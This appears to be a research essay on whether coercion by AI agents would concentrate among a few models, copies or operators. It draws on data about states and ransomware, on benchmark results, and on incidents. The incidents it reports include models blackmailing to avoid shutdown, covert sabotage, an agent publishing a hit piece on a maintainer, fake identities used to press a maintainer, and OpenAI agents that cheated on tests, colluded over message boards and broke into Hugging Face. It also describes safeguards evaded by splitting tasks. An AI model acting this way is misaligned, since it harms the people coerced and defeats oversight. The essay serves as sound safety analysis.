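States have no police force above them, and they make threats much less often. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) identified 210 cases in which one or more states demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. The count excludes threats meant only to deter, threats made during a war, and cases in which a state simply seized what it wanted. Because some threats came from several states at once, the 210 cases include 242 pairs of a threatening state and a target.

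Japan made 28 of the 242 threats, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom 26 each, and the United States 21. These four states made 42% of the threats, and the top ten made 66%. If 190 states, roughly the number that existed by 2001, had all been equally likely to make threats, the top ten would have made about a sixth of them. That baseline is crude because many of those states didn't exist for most of the period, but the gap is clearly too large to be luck.

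The targets were less concentrated. China was the target in 24 of the 210 cases, many of them Japanese demands, and the ten most frequent targets accounted for 40%.

Power explains part of the pattern. Eight major powers made 55% of the threats, and in 78% of the pairings the threatening state spent more on its military than its target did. But power doesn't make threats inevitable. The ten states that made the most threats include all of the major powers except China, along with Turkey, Iraq and South Africa, which aren't major powers.

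Threats from more powerful states didn't succeed more often, either. The target fully complied in 36% of cases when the threatening state had the larger military budget, and in 60% when it had the smaller one. Sechser suggests that giving in to a powerful state does more damage to the target's reputation, so the target has more reason to resist. Another possibility is that weaker states make threats only when they expect to succeed, and these percentages don't adjust for such differences.

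Opportunity matters too, because 123 of the 210 cases involved territory, and states mostly dispute territory with nearby states. A lasting national disposition is a less convincing explanation, because Japan made most of its threats in the 1930s, and the five-year period with the most threats was 1935 to 1939, when both Japan and Germany were expanding. This looks more like the conduct of particular governments. Democracy made little difference, since democracies made 36% of the threats and accounted for about 32% of the years that states spent in the data.

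### Rivals that keep returning to the same dispute

Charles Gochman and Zeev Maoz found in 1984 that relatively few states took part in a disproportionate share of militarised disputes, which include displays and limited uses of force as well as threats. Maoz later used the term "fightaholism" for the extreme cases in *Pacifism and Fightaholism in International Politics* (2004), a history of conflict among states and pairs of states from 1816 to 1992.

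A state can be aggressive towards one neighbour and peaceful towards the rest, so counting by pairs of states gives a different result. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classed 63 of them, about 5%, as enduring. Enduring rivals such as India and Pakistan account for about 45% of militarised disputes between 1816 and 1986, and for roughly half of the wars since 1816.

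Some of this concentration follows from the definition. A common rule counts a rivalry as enduring only if the pair has had at least six disputes, so enduring rivalries are bound to account for more than their share of disputes. The number of rivalries also varies from 34 to 290 depending on the definition, and a comparison of six databases found only 23 that appeared in all of them. Still, some pairs do fight repeatedly, which suggests that settling the issue they keep fighting over could be a remedy, distinct from restraining an aggressor or protecting a victim.

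### Which case is closer to AI agents?

Ransomware is organised more like AI agents. A developer makes one product that many people use, as an AI company does with a model, and newcomers can enter easily. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers may be able to cut off many aggressive agents at once, much as the police disrupted LockBit's affiliates through its administrator. It would have less control over a model that anyone can download. These are inferences from how the two are organised, since nobody has measured whether new coercive AI agents replace those that are removed.

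States are a better comparison than ransomware groups for how ordinary agents come to make threats. Ransomware affiliates join a criminal business to extort money, while states usually have other dealings with one another and threaten only occasionally. The vending-machine agent was closer to a state, since its main business was trade. Agents that deal with the same partners for months could also develop something like rivalries, especially if they remember past disputes.

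Ransomware is probably the better guide to whether harm from AI coercion would concentrate, because AI agents can also operate at large scale and are easy to copy. There are fewer than 200 states, and they can't be copied. But if most AI coercion comes from agents with legitimate jobs, looking only for habitual offenders could miss much of it, as it could among states, where minor powers made 45% of the threats in Sechser's data.

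## Which AI agents make threats, in tests and in real incidents?

Most AI agents that researchers have tested for coercion have ordinary jobs, such as booking meetings or getting code approved, so they resemble states more than ransomware gangs, whose main business is extortion. The tests measure how often particular models make threats in invented situations. There are also two well-documented cases of agents pressuring real people, but nobody has counted the threats that agents make in real use.

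### Agents told to coerce

Smith and colleagues ran the most detailed test. Besides the scheduling negotiations, they had one agent ask another to approve a piece of code, a research report or a plan for handling personal data. Every proposal had a flaw that justified rejecting it. The researchers told the first agent to win approval by coercion and gave it tools that made its threats believable. For example, it could file a delay report against the reviewer or report a named employee to HR. Six models each played the aggressor in 1,800 of these reviews.

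| Model told to coerce | Refused to | Made a threat | Used a tool that put a named person at risk | Won approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 100% | 65% | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1% | 100% | 91% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1% | 98% | 64% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 71% | 24% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The two Claude models made threats only in the scheduling negotiations. Across all settings, Opus 4.6 threatened in 17 of 2,221 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. Sonnet 4.6 mostly refused the instruction outright, but Opus 4.6 refused only a quarter of the time. In at least half of the reviews, Opus 4.6 didn't refuse, threaten or use any of the punitive tools. It seems to have accepted the task and then argued its case.

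Gemini, Grok and Kimi account for about 81% of the reviews that contained a threat, but they are half of the models in the test, and a fourth model threatened most of the time. The models that held back were the exceptions. Because every model had orders to coerce, the test measures obedience as much as aggression. Its results are most relevant to operators who want threats made, and they would have had little trouble finding a willing model.

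Instructing agents to coerce reviewers raised the approval rate slightly on average but made no detectable difference in the data-protection reviews. Persistence may explain part of this increase, because the coercing agents could keep trying after a rejection and the agents in the ordinary runs could not. When reviewers approved a proposal after a threat, they never gave the threat as their reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that either the arguments alone persuaded the reviewers, or the arguments gave reviewers a way to concede without seeming to back down.

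In the scheduling negotiations, assistants ordered to coerce won their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when they negotiated fairly. But they often failed to book any meeting, which cancelled out much of the gain. Most of these failures came against Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the aggressor rejected. Gemini and Grok never got even an acceptable slot when they tried to coerce Sonnet 4.6, though they always got one when they negotiated fairly.

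Threats can't explain all of the wins, either. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 hardly threatened anyone, yet the same instruction improved their results considerably against the other two models. The instruction probably made them bargain harder.

### Agents that nobody told to coerce

An agent that coerces on its own initiative raises a different concern, because its operator may not know it is doing so. Researchers test for this behavior by giving an agent an ordinary job, without asking for misconduct, and watching what it does.

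*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in 35 workplace scenarios based on the "fraud triangle", a theory from criminology that explains fraud by pressure on the offender, an opportunity and a way to justify the act. In each scenario, an agent doing routine tasks comes across a source of pressure, such as its planned shutdown, and an opportunity to misbehave. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times per model, then repeated the test without the pressure, without the opportunity, and without either. The misconduct ranges from deception and sabotage to coercing people, so the rates below cover more than threats.

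| Share of runs with misconduct | Pressure and opportunity | Pressure only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Average of all ten models | 24.3% | 8.0% | 17.2% | 0.5% |

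Every model behaved well when it had neither a motive nor an opportunity to misbehave. When models had both, their behavior ranged from almost never misbehaving to misbehaving in most runs. Newer versions misbehaved less than the ones they replaced. GPT-5.5 misbehaved a third as often as GPT-5.4, and Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did, compared with 7% of the time for Sonnet 4.5. Every developer in the table has since released newer models, so the ranking may be out of date.

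On average, opportunity had a larger effect on misconduct than pressure did, and two smaller OpenAI models misbehaved slightly more often without the pressure. If the same holds for coercion, an agent wouldn't need to be under pressure to make a threat, and having leverage over someone might be enough. This inference is based on misconduct in general rather than a count of threats.

### What became of the blackmail tests

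Much of the public worry about AI threats dates from a 2025 test in which Anthropic put models from several companies in a simulated workplace where they could blackmail someone to prevent their own shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the person in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79% (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and *Agentic Misalignment* reports that the company had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

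Current models blackmail far less often than those tested in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports 48 new runs of the blackmail scenario and a related one about corporate espionage, and no model took the harmful action in any of them. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that is well below the 2025 rates.

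Anthropic's series of perfect scores does not prove that the problem is solved. Haiku 4.5, the first model in that series, often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore declined to publish the model's full results at the time. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company wrote that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations.

Training can also lower a model's blackmail rate on a test without fixing its behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on invented scenarios similar to the test, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic got better results by training a model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Because that training looks nothing like the blackmail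 test, the model probably learned something more general.

Researchers have therefore moved on to less familiar scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory where the agent had reason to object to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs, although most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly. Sabotage isn't coercion, but the covert behavior was again concentrated in one model.

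Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking. They had searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and refined this one mainly against two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A version refined against another model might have produced bad behaviour in that model instead. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model that never misbehaved in them could still have a true rate of about 16%.

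It isn't clear whether models behave better or worse when they recognize a test. In the 2025 experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real, which would mean that tests understate the danger. But in the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected a test in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model, and also sabotaged the work the most. Its rate of sabotage was about the same whether or not it had mentioned the suspicion. Some models may behave worse in tests because they treat them as fiction.

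### Two maintainers under pressure

Both of the best-documented incidents involve open-source software, which volunteers maintain and anyone may propose changes to. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

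Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and Lynch and colleagues call it coercion. The post fits the definition used here if the agent was still trying to change his decision, because it harmed him for refusing. If the agent only wanted to retaliate, the post was punishment without a demand. The agent's code was never accepted, since the maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having. Shambaugh still suffered for refusing: about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, and had to withdraw the article.

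It is unclear whether the agent or its operator was the aggressor. The anonymous operator came forward a few days later and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He gave the agent little supervision, and told it to "act more professional" when it mentioned negative reactions. But he had given it a personality file that included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when it was right. He left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

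Shambaugh believes the operator, but no outsider can confirm the account. Nobody can tell which model wrote the post either, because the operator rotated between models from several companies, and the AI Incident Database lists the model as unknown. This is one of the few known cases of an agent pressuring somebody outside a test, but it can't show which models are aggressive. It suggests that a few lines of ordinary English from an operator may be enough to make an agent combative.

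The other incident began as a test in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which assesses advanced models for the government, gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the agents access to the real internet and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive or pressure people. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

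AISI describes this as social engineering and mentions no threat against the maintainer, so it was closer to deception than to coercion. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was not a threat either. The Shambaugh case is the only one of these incidents that comes close to a clear threat or punishment.

The AISI test does offer something rare, which is a count of the runs in which nothing happened.

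| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 stands out, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide between it and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time. That figure assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because later agents found messages and accounts that an earlier agent had left for others to use. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had none.

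Both maintainers could block an agent's task by refusing. This may be a common setting for coercion, or people may notice it there only because open-source disputes happen in public.

### The model, the situation or the run?

In Zhang and colleagues' test, misconduct depended about equally on the model and the situation. The ten models' average misconduct rates ranged from below 1% to 33%, and the average rates for the test's four versions ranged from below 1% to 24%. Either factor alone could bring the rate close to zero. Sonnet 4.6 behaved well in every version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved well when it had neither pressure nor opportunity.

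Other work also shows large effects of the situation. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that unsanctioned behaviour increased both when goals conflicted and when the AI itself was threatened. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Gomez gave ten models in the blackmail scenario an independent channel for raising their concerns. Blackmail fell from 38.7% to 1.2%, with no change to the models themselves. But models can also differ greatly in the same situation. In Smith and colleagues' reviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro made threats almost every time and Sonnet 4.6 almost never, although both had orders to coerce.

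Unless a model always or never makes threats, whether it makes one depends heavily on the individual run. Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 in a scenario where a company founder was hiding a payment to himself from investors. In one run it helped him cover up the payment, in another it recognised the problem and refused, and in a third it warned the investors without his knowledge. Models' answers to plain questions can also vary this way. In an example from *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 switched its answer to a question about being disconnected almost every time, though the researchers picked this example because the answers varied so much.

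If the situations that lead models to make threats are rare in ordinary use, as developers hope, most copies of even a badly behaved model would never threaten anyone. Harm would cluster in those situations, whichever models were involved. This inference depends on how many models are like Sonnet 4.6 and how many are like Gemini 3.1 Pro. If most models can be led to make threats, removing the worst one would leave much of the danger in place.

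### Why a threat rate is not a measure of harm

Tests put every model in the same tempting situation equally often, but in real work some models face such situations more often than others. Suppose one model makes a threat at every opportunity but has only 1,000 opportunities a year, while a more popular model has a million and makes a threat in 1% of them. The popular model would make 10,000 threats a year and the other 1,000, even though the other would appear a hundred times as aggressive in a test.

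Threats also differ in how much they harm the victim. In Smith and colleagues' reviews, Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of runs and Opus 4.6 in none, but each won approval 18% of the time, so by that measure Kimi's threats gave it no advantage over Opus. Kimi also used tools that put a named person at risk in 64% of its runs, and in a real company that person might have suffered whatever the reviewer decided. In the Shambaugh case, a single blog post damaged someone's reputation even though it won no concession.

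No test so far has measured such losses, because the victims and their money are imaginary. To estimate the losses, an operator would have to record how often its agents have a chance to coerce someone, how often they do it, and what the victim loses each time.

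## Does the answer change if we count copies, models or operators?

Criminologists count people, and each person has one body, one character and one criminal record. Thousands of copies of an AI agent can share one model's character, but each copy has its own instructions and memory. An operator may run many copies of several models, and is usually the only one with money to pay a fine. "A few aggressors" could therefore mean a few copies, a few models or a few operators, and the same threats can look concentrated or widespread depending on which we count.

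*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story about a homeowner who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some of these agents have been using a defence contractor's network. It isn't clear whether the story contains one AI actor or dozens.

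Philosophers haven't settled what counts as a single AI agent either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six things that an AI "self" could be, including the trained model, a single running copy, all the copies together, and a character that appears in many of them. People can work on prevention without settling the question, as long as they choose a unit that explains why the threats happen and that somebody can act on.

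### The same threats, counted three ways

Suppose there are ten models with 100 copies each. Every copy of one model makes 10 threats, and the copies of the other nine average 0.1 each. The aggressive model makes 1,000 of the 1,090 threats, or about 92%. But those threats are spread evenly across its 100 copies, so the most aggressive 1% of all copies make only about 9% of the total.

We can quantify this difference with the effective number of perpetrators. To calculate it, we square each perpetrator's share of the threats, add up the squares and divide one by the result. The effective number is ten if ten models each make a tenth of the threats, and one if a single model makes them all. In the example, the squares add up to 0.917² + 9 × 0.009², or about 0.84, so the effective number of models is about 1.2. The same calculation for copies gives about 118.

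Now suppose all ten models are equally peaceful, and ten operators run 100 copies each, ten of each model. One operator orders its copies to make threats, and each makes 10, while the other operators' copies still average 0.1. The total is again 1,090 threats.

| Effective number of | One aggressive model | One malicious operator |
|---|---|---|
| Copies (out of 1,000) | 118 | 118 |
| Models (out of 10) | 1.2 | 10 |
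| Operators (out of 10) | 10 | 1.2 |

The left-hand column assumes that the ten operators use all the models equally. An investigator with records only for individual copies would see the same figures in both cases and couldn't tell whether to contact the developer or the police. These numbers are invented, since nobody has counted real threats by model or operator. But they show why a record of threats needs to include which model made each one and for whom.

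### Why copies of a model may act together

The example assumes that copies of a model share a propensity to threaten. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives some support for this, arguing that character traits belong to the model and reappear across its copies. The main objection is that the copies aren't psychologically connected, and two of them can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. That is a good reason to doubt that they form one mind, but it matters less here because copies can have the same propensity without sharing a mind, just as two people can have the same temper.

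Copies that share a propensity to make threats may still act at different times. Suppose that each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of making a threat this week. The average number that do so is ten, whether or not they act independently. If they act independently, the number will nearly always fall between 4 and 17. If they all respond to the same trigger in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none will make a threat and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will.

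Real copies would probably fall in between. If n copies each have a chance p of making a threat, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number of threats is np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation for the thousand copies from about 3 to about 32. Watching all of them for a week would then give roughly as much information about how likely a copy is to make a threat as watching ten independent copies.

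Correlation therefore makes quiet periods less reassuring and bad periods harder to interpret. One model can account for nearly all of a year's threats just because its copies met the trigger and the other models' copies didn't. To show that the model is more aggressive, somebody would have to test the other models in the same situation.

Anderson describes two ways in which copies could behave badly together. Bad behaviour can spread from one agent to another, or something in their shared environment can trigger it in each agent separately. Isolating the agents from one another would stop only the spread between them.

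### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how misconduct spreads among copies. The agents broke in to get information instead of threatening anyone for it, so most of what they did was not coercion. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the independent evaluator's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research.

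OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant each agent to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible in the intended way. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat, discovered they could leave messages for one another, and began to work together.

| Group | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Launched | Tens of thousands |
| Used the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |
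| Coordinated the attack | 11 |
| Considered alerting a human | 3 to 6 |
| Alerted a human | 0 |

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents ever used the board. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the effective number of models was about 1.1. This could be because the research model was more prone to misconduct or because more copies of it were running.

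It is better to compare only the agents that found the board. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that METR obtained by searching for such agents. If it accounts for 5% of the 700 attackers, about 30% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of the research model's agents. This is a rough inference from rounded figures, but it suggests that the models did differ.

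#### Initiators

A few agents had a large influence. One set up the main message board. Another, which had the same task but a much larger budget, took over the first agent's work and became the main organiser of the cheating. METR estimates that this organiser sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it, though because the sample was small, the true share could be about 15% to 50%.

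But the leaders don't seem to be a distinct group with an unusual character. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% on its first day to about 5% two days later, as others took over, and it played only a secondary part in the attack. Its larger budget probably explains much of its influence. Other agents had set up a message board about five hours before the main one, so the idea didn't depend on a single inventive copy.

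Clearing away the earlier messages didn't help for long either. When OpenAI replaced the compromised system on July 6, it took down a previous board without recognising its significance, and new agents had built another by July 8. OpenAI later found that its agents had learned during training to use improvised channels, and that training had rewarded them for it. A habit that some copies picked up had become part of the model, so every later copy had it too.

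#### Followers

Most agents joined without orders. METR used an AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about how their work would be scored, or access to the scoring system, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 aimed to help other agents. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail.

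Some organisers asked agents to run experiments that would probably ruin the agents' chances of passing the test. When agents hesitated, these organisers pressed them to keep their promises. One told an agent that it had nothing left to lose and that the results would save hundreds of others. This is persuasion under the definitions used here, because the organiser gave the agent reasons to agree and did not threaten to punish a refusal.

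#### Refusers

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few of them can have refused. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined. Most of the agents that didn't join probably stopped running too early, or arrived too late, to take part.

METR describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another carried on but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. So agents rarely objected, though their objections sometimes worked.

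#### Did the misconduct spread?

The timing suggests that it did. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

However, these agents were not a random sample. Anderson points out that they would have been unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. OpenAI's figures support this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part if OpenAI had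 allowed them to reason for longer.

Two agents on the board separately thought of creating personal mailboxes, about five hours apart, and others then copied the idea. Threats could spread the same way, with several copies thinking of the same threat and many more imitating it once it succeeded. This is an inference from a case of cheating and hacking, and nobody has tested it for coercion.

The participation figures are also less certain than they look, because most of the transcripts were read by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators relied on it because they had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts. They found no sign that it had lied but couldn't rule it out.

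### A few people with many agents

Harm can concentrate in a few operators even if no model is unusually aggressive. In Smith and colleagues' tests, three of the six models made threats almost every time somebody told them to. One person who gave that instruction to 10,000 copies could cause more coercion than all the agents that coerce without being told to. Someone who hijacked other people's agents could do the same.

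In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude to run a spying campaign. According to Anderson, the group got past the safeguards by having Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and give them to other copies. A coercer could divide up a threat in the same way. One copy could research a company's weak points, a second could draft a letter and a third could send it. A test of each copy might find no aggressor, even though the operator is one.

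Operators also unintentionally affect propensity through the software and instructions they give a model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions OpenAI uses in its public products instead of the lighter instructions it uses for research. These were preliminary experiments by the company responsible, and they measured break-ins rather than threats. If coercion responds similarly, a careless operator's agents could be far more aggressive than a careful operator's, even when both use the same model.

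The share of harm that a few operators would cause depends on how often ordinary agents make threats unprompted. Neither the ordinary agents' rate nor the operators' is known, but suppose that a million ordinary agents each make a threat with probability 0.001 in a year, and one malicious operator's agents make 9,000. The operator then accounts for 90% of the 10,000 threats. If the ordinary agents' probability were 0.1, they would make 100,000 threats and the operator's share would fall to about 8%.

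### Unequal power

Agents that make threats equally often can still cause very unequal harm. Suppose 990 agents each control $10,000 and ten each control $10 million. Every agent makes one threat a year, and the damage from each threat is proportional to the money the agent controls. The ten richest agents make 1% of the threats and cause 91% of the harm. The effective number of perpetrators is 1,000 if measured by threats and about 12 if measured by harm.

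Power could be money, control of a supply that others depend on, access to private files, or a large computing budget. The two organisers on the message board had the same task, and the one with the larger computing budget ended up directing far more of the others.

But damage may not rise in proportion to power. States gave in less often to threats when the state threatening them had the larger military budget. If agents behaved similarly, powerful ones might win fewer concessions per threat but do more damage when they carried a threat out. They might also face closer supervision, because their operators would have more to lose. Without records of what agents control and what their victims lose, we can't say how unequal the harm would be.

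### Who could act?

Different people can act on each kind of concentration.

| Source of the harm | Where the harm concentrates | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| A model prone to threats | One model, across many copies and operators | Its developer |
| Threats that spread between copies | One group of copies, in a short time | Whoever runs the systems they share |
| A malicious operator | One operator, perhaps using several models | Police and the operator's suppliers |
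| Unequal power | A few copies in strong positions | Whoever gives agents money or access |

Developers can act on the most copies. In the first example above, withdrawing the aggressive model would remove 92% of the threats but only 10% of the copies. In the second, withdrawing any one model would remove 10% of the threats, while cutting off the malicious operator would remove 92%.

Even a developer with full control may need time to find every copy. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20. It reports that it had shut down work with that family of models by July 23, and that it stopped all training and use of the main research model on July 25. It then found another version from the same family and shut that down on July 29. Shutting copies down also doesn't remove the material they leave behind. On July 19, agents based on a different model used material from the earlier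 ones to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it.

Acting against operators requires knowing who they are. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that make banks check their customers' identities. They argue that thin identity won't be enough, because operators can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They also want "thick" identity, which would group agents by shared goals so that penalties fall on whatever makes the decisions.

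They explain why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. In the same way, shutting down one copy won't deter a group of copies that pursue a common goal, since the others can carry on. But if each copy cares only about its own user's task, penalising all of them punishes users who did nothing wrong.

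Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, with human owners but AI managers, that would hold the money and computing power its agents need. A company that did harm could lose those resources, so its AI managers would have a reason to keep out agents that might cause harm. The idea is untested and assumes that agents respond to financial penalties. It could also give whoever manages such a company more to threaten others with, because the company gathers resources for many agents.

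## Would competition keep aggressive agents rare?

Withdrawing an aggressive model or cutting off a malicious operator achieves little if others take up their opportunities, as new ransomware groups did after police disrupted LockBit. How far others replace them depends on whether aggression becomes more rewarding when fewer agents practise it. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain animal behaviour, addresses this question. It applies wherever successful behaviour becomes more common, including when people copy whatever works best for their neighbours.

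### The hawk-dove game

The standard model of aggression is the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out the rules. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk attacks until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. Two doves share the resource. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury.

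| Average payoff | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| To a hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| To a dove | 0 | V/2 |

For coercion, V is roughly what a victim concedes, and C is the damage when neither side gives way.

If hawks make up a share p of the population, a hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average and a dove earns (1 − p)V/2. These payoffs are equal when p = V/C. Below that share, hawks earn more than doves and spread, and above it they earn less and decline. If the value of the prize (V) is greater than the damage from a fight (C), hawks always earn more and take over completely.

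Carr (2025), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, uses a prize of 2 and a cost of 10, which gives a stable share of 20%.

| Share of hawks | A hawk earns | A dove earns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.9 | Hawks increase |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | No change |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.7 | Hawks decline |

Competition can keep hawks in the minority, but a fifth of the population is far more than a few agents. If all the hawks are equally active, the top 1% of agents make only 5% of the attacks. The same balance holds with no distinct group of aggressors, if every agent attacks 20% of the time, so the model predicts how common aggression will be but not how concentrated.

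### Why removing hawks may not last

Suppose an authority turns half of the hawks into doves, which cuts the hawks' share to 10%. Hawks then meet fewer rivals and more doves, so a hawk earns 1.4 and a dove 0.9, and aggression returns. Carr also gives every animal a basic payoff of 4. If each behaviour grows in proportion to its total payoff, hawks recover to about 15% of the population after six rounds and 17% after ten.

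A permanent penalty works better than a single purge. When hawks make up 10% of the population, they earn 0.5 more per encounter than doves, so a penalty that lowers their average payoff by 0.5 per encounter would keep them at 10% for as long as the authority imposed it.

Halving the prize to 1 also lowers the stable share of hawks to 10%, without anyone having to remove them. Doubling the harm from a fight, C, to 20 lowers the share to 10% too, but reduces total harm by less. Two hawks meet in a fraction p² of encounters, so the average harm per encounter is p² × C. That is 0.4 in the original example, 0.1 with the smaller prize and 0.2 with the more harmful fights.

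These results depend on agents copying successful strategies, meeting at random and being equally strong. Real aggressors choose their victims, and a hawk that could recognise doves and deal only with them would earn 2 every time, however many other hawks there were. With these payoffs, an agent strong enough to win more than five fights in six profits from attacking everybody, including hawks. Competition would do little to restrain such an agent, so a few powerful aggressors could persist even where ordinary ones do badly.

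### Extortion between regular partners

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can apply subtler pressure. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide every round whether to give up something to help the other. Both do better if both help than if neither does, but in any single round each player keeps more by not helping.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that guarantee a player a fixed multiple of its partner's gains. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simple version, in which the extortioner never helps after its partner has refused, and helps with probability (b + χc)/(c + χb) after its partner has helped. Here b is the benefit of receiving help, c is the cost of giving it and χ is the multiple.

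If b is 3, c is 1 and the extortioner wants twice its partner's gain, that probability is 5/7. Against a partner that always helps, the extortioner gains about 2.29 per round and the partner about 1.14. Each would gain 2 if both always helped. If the partner helps only half the time, both gains fall by half, so a partner that cares only about its own gains does best to keep helping.

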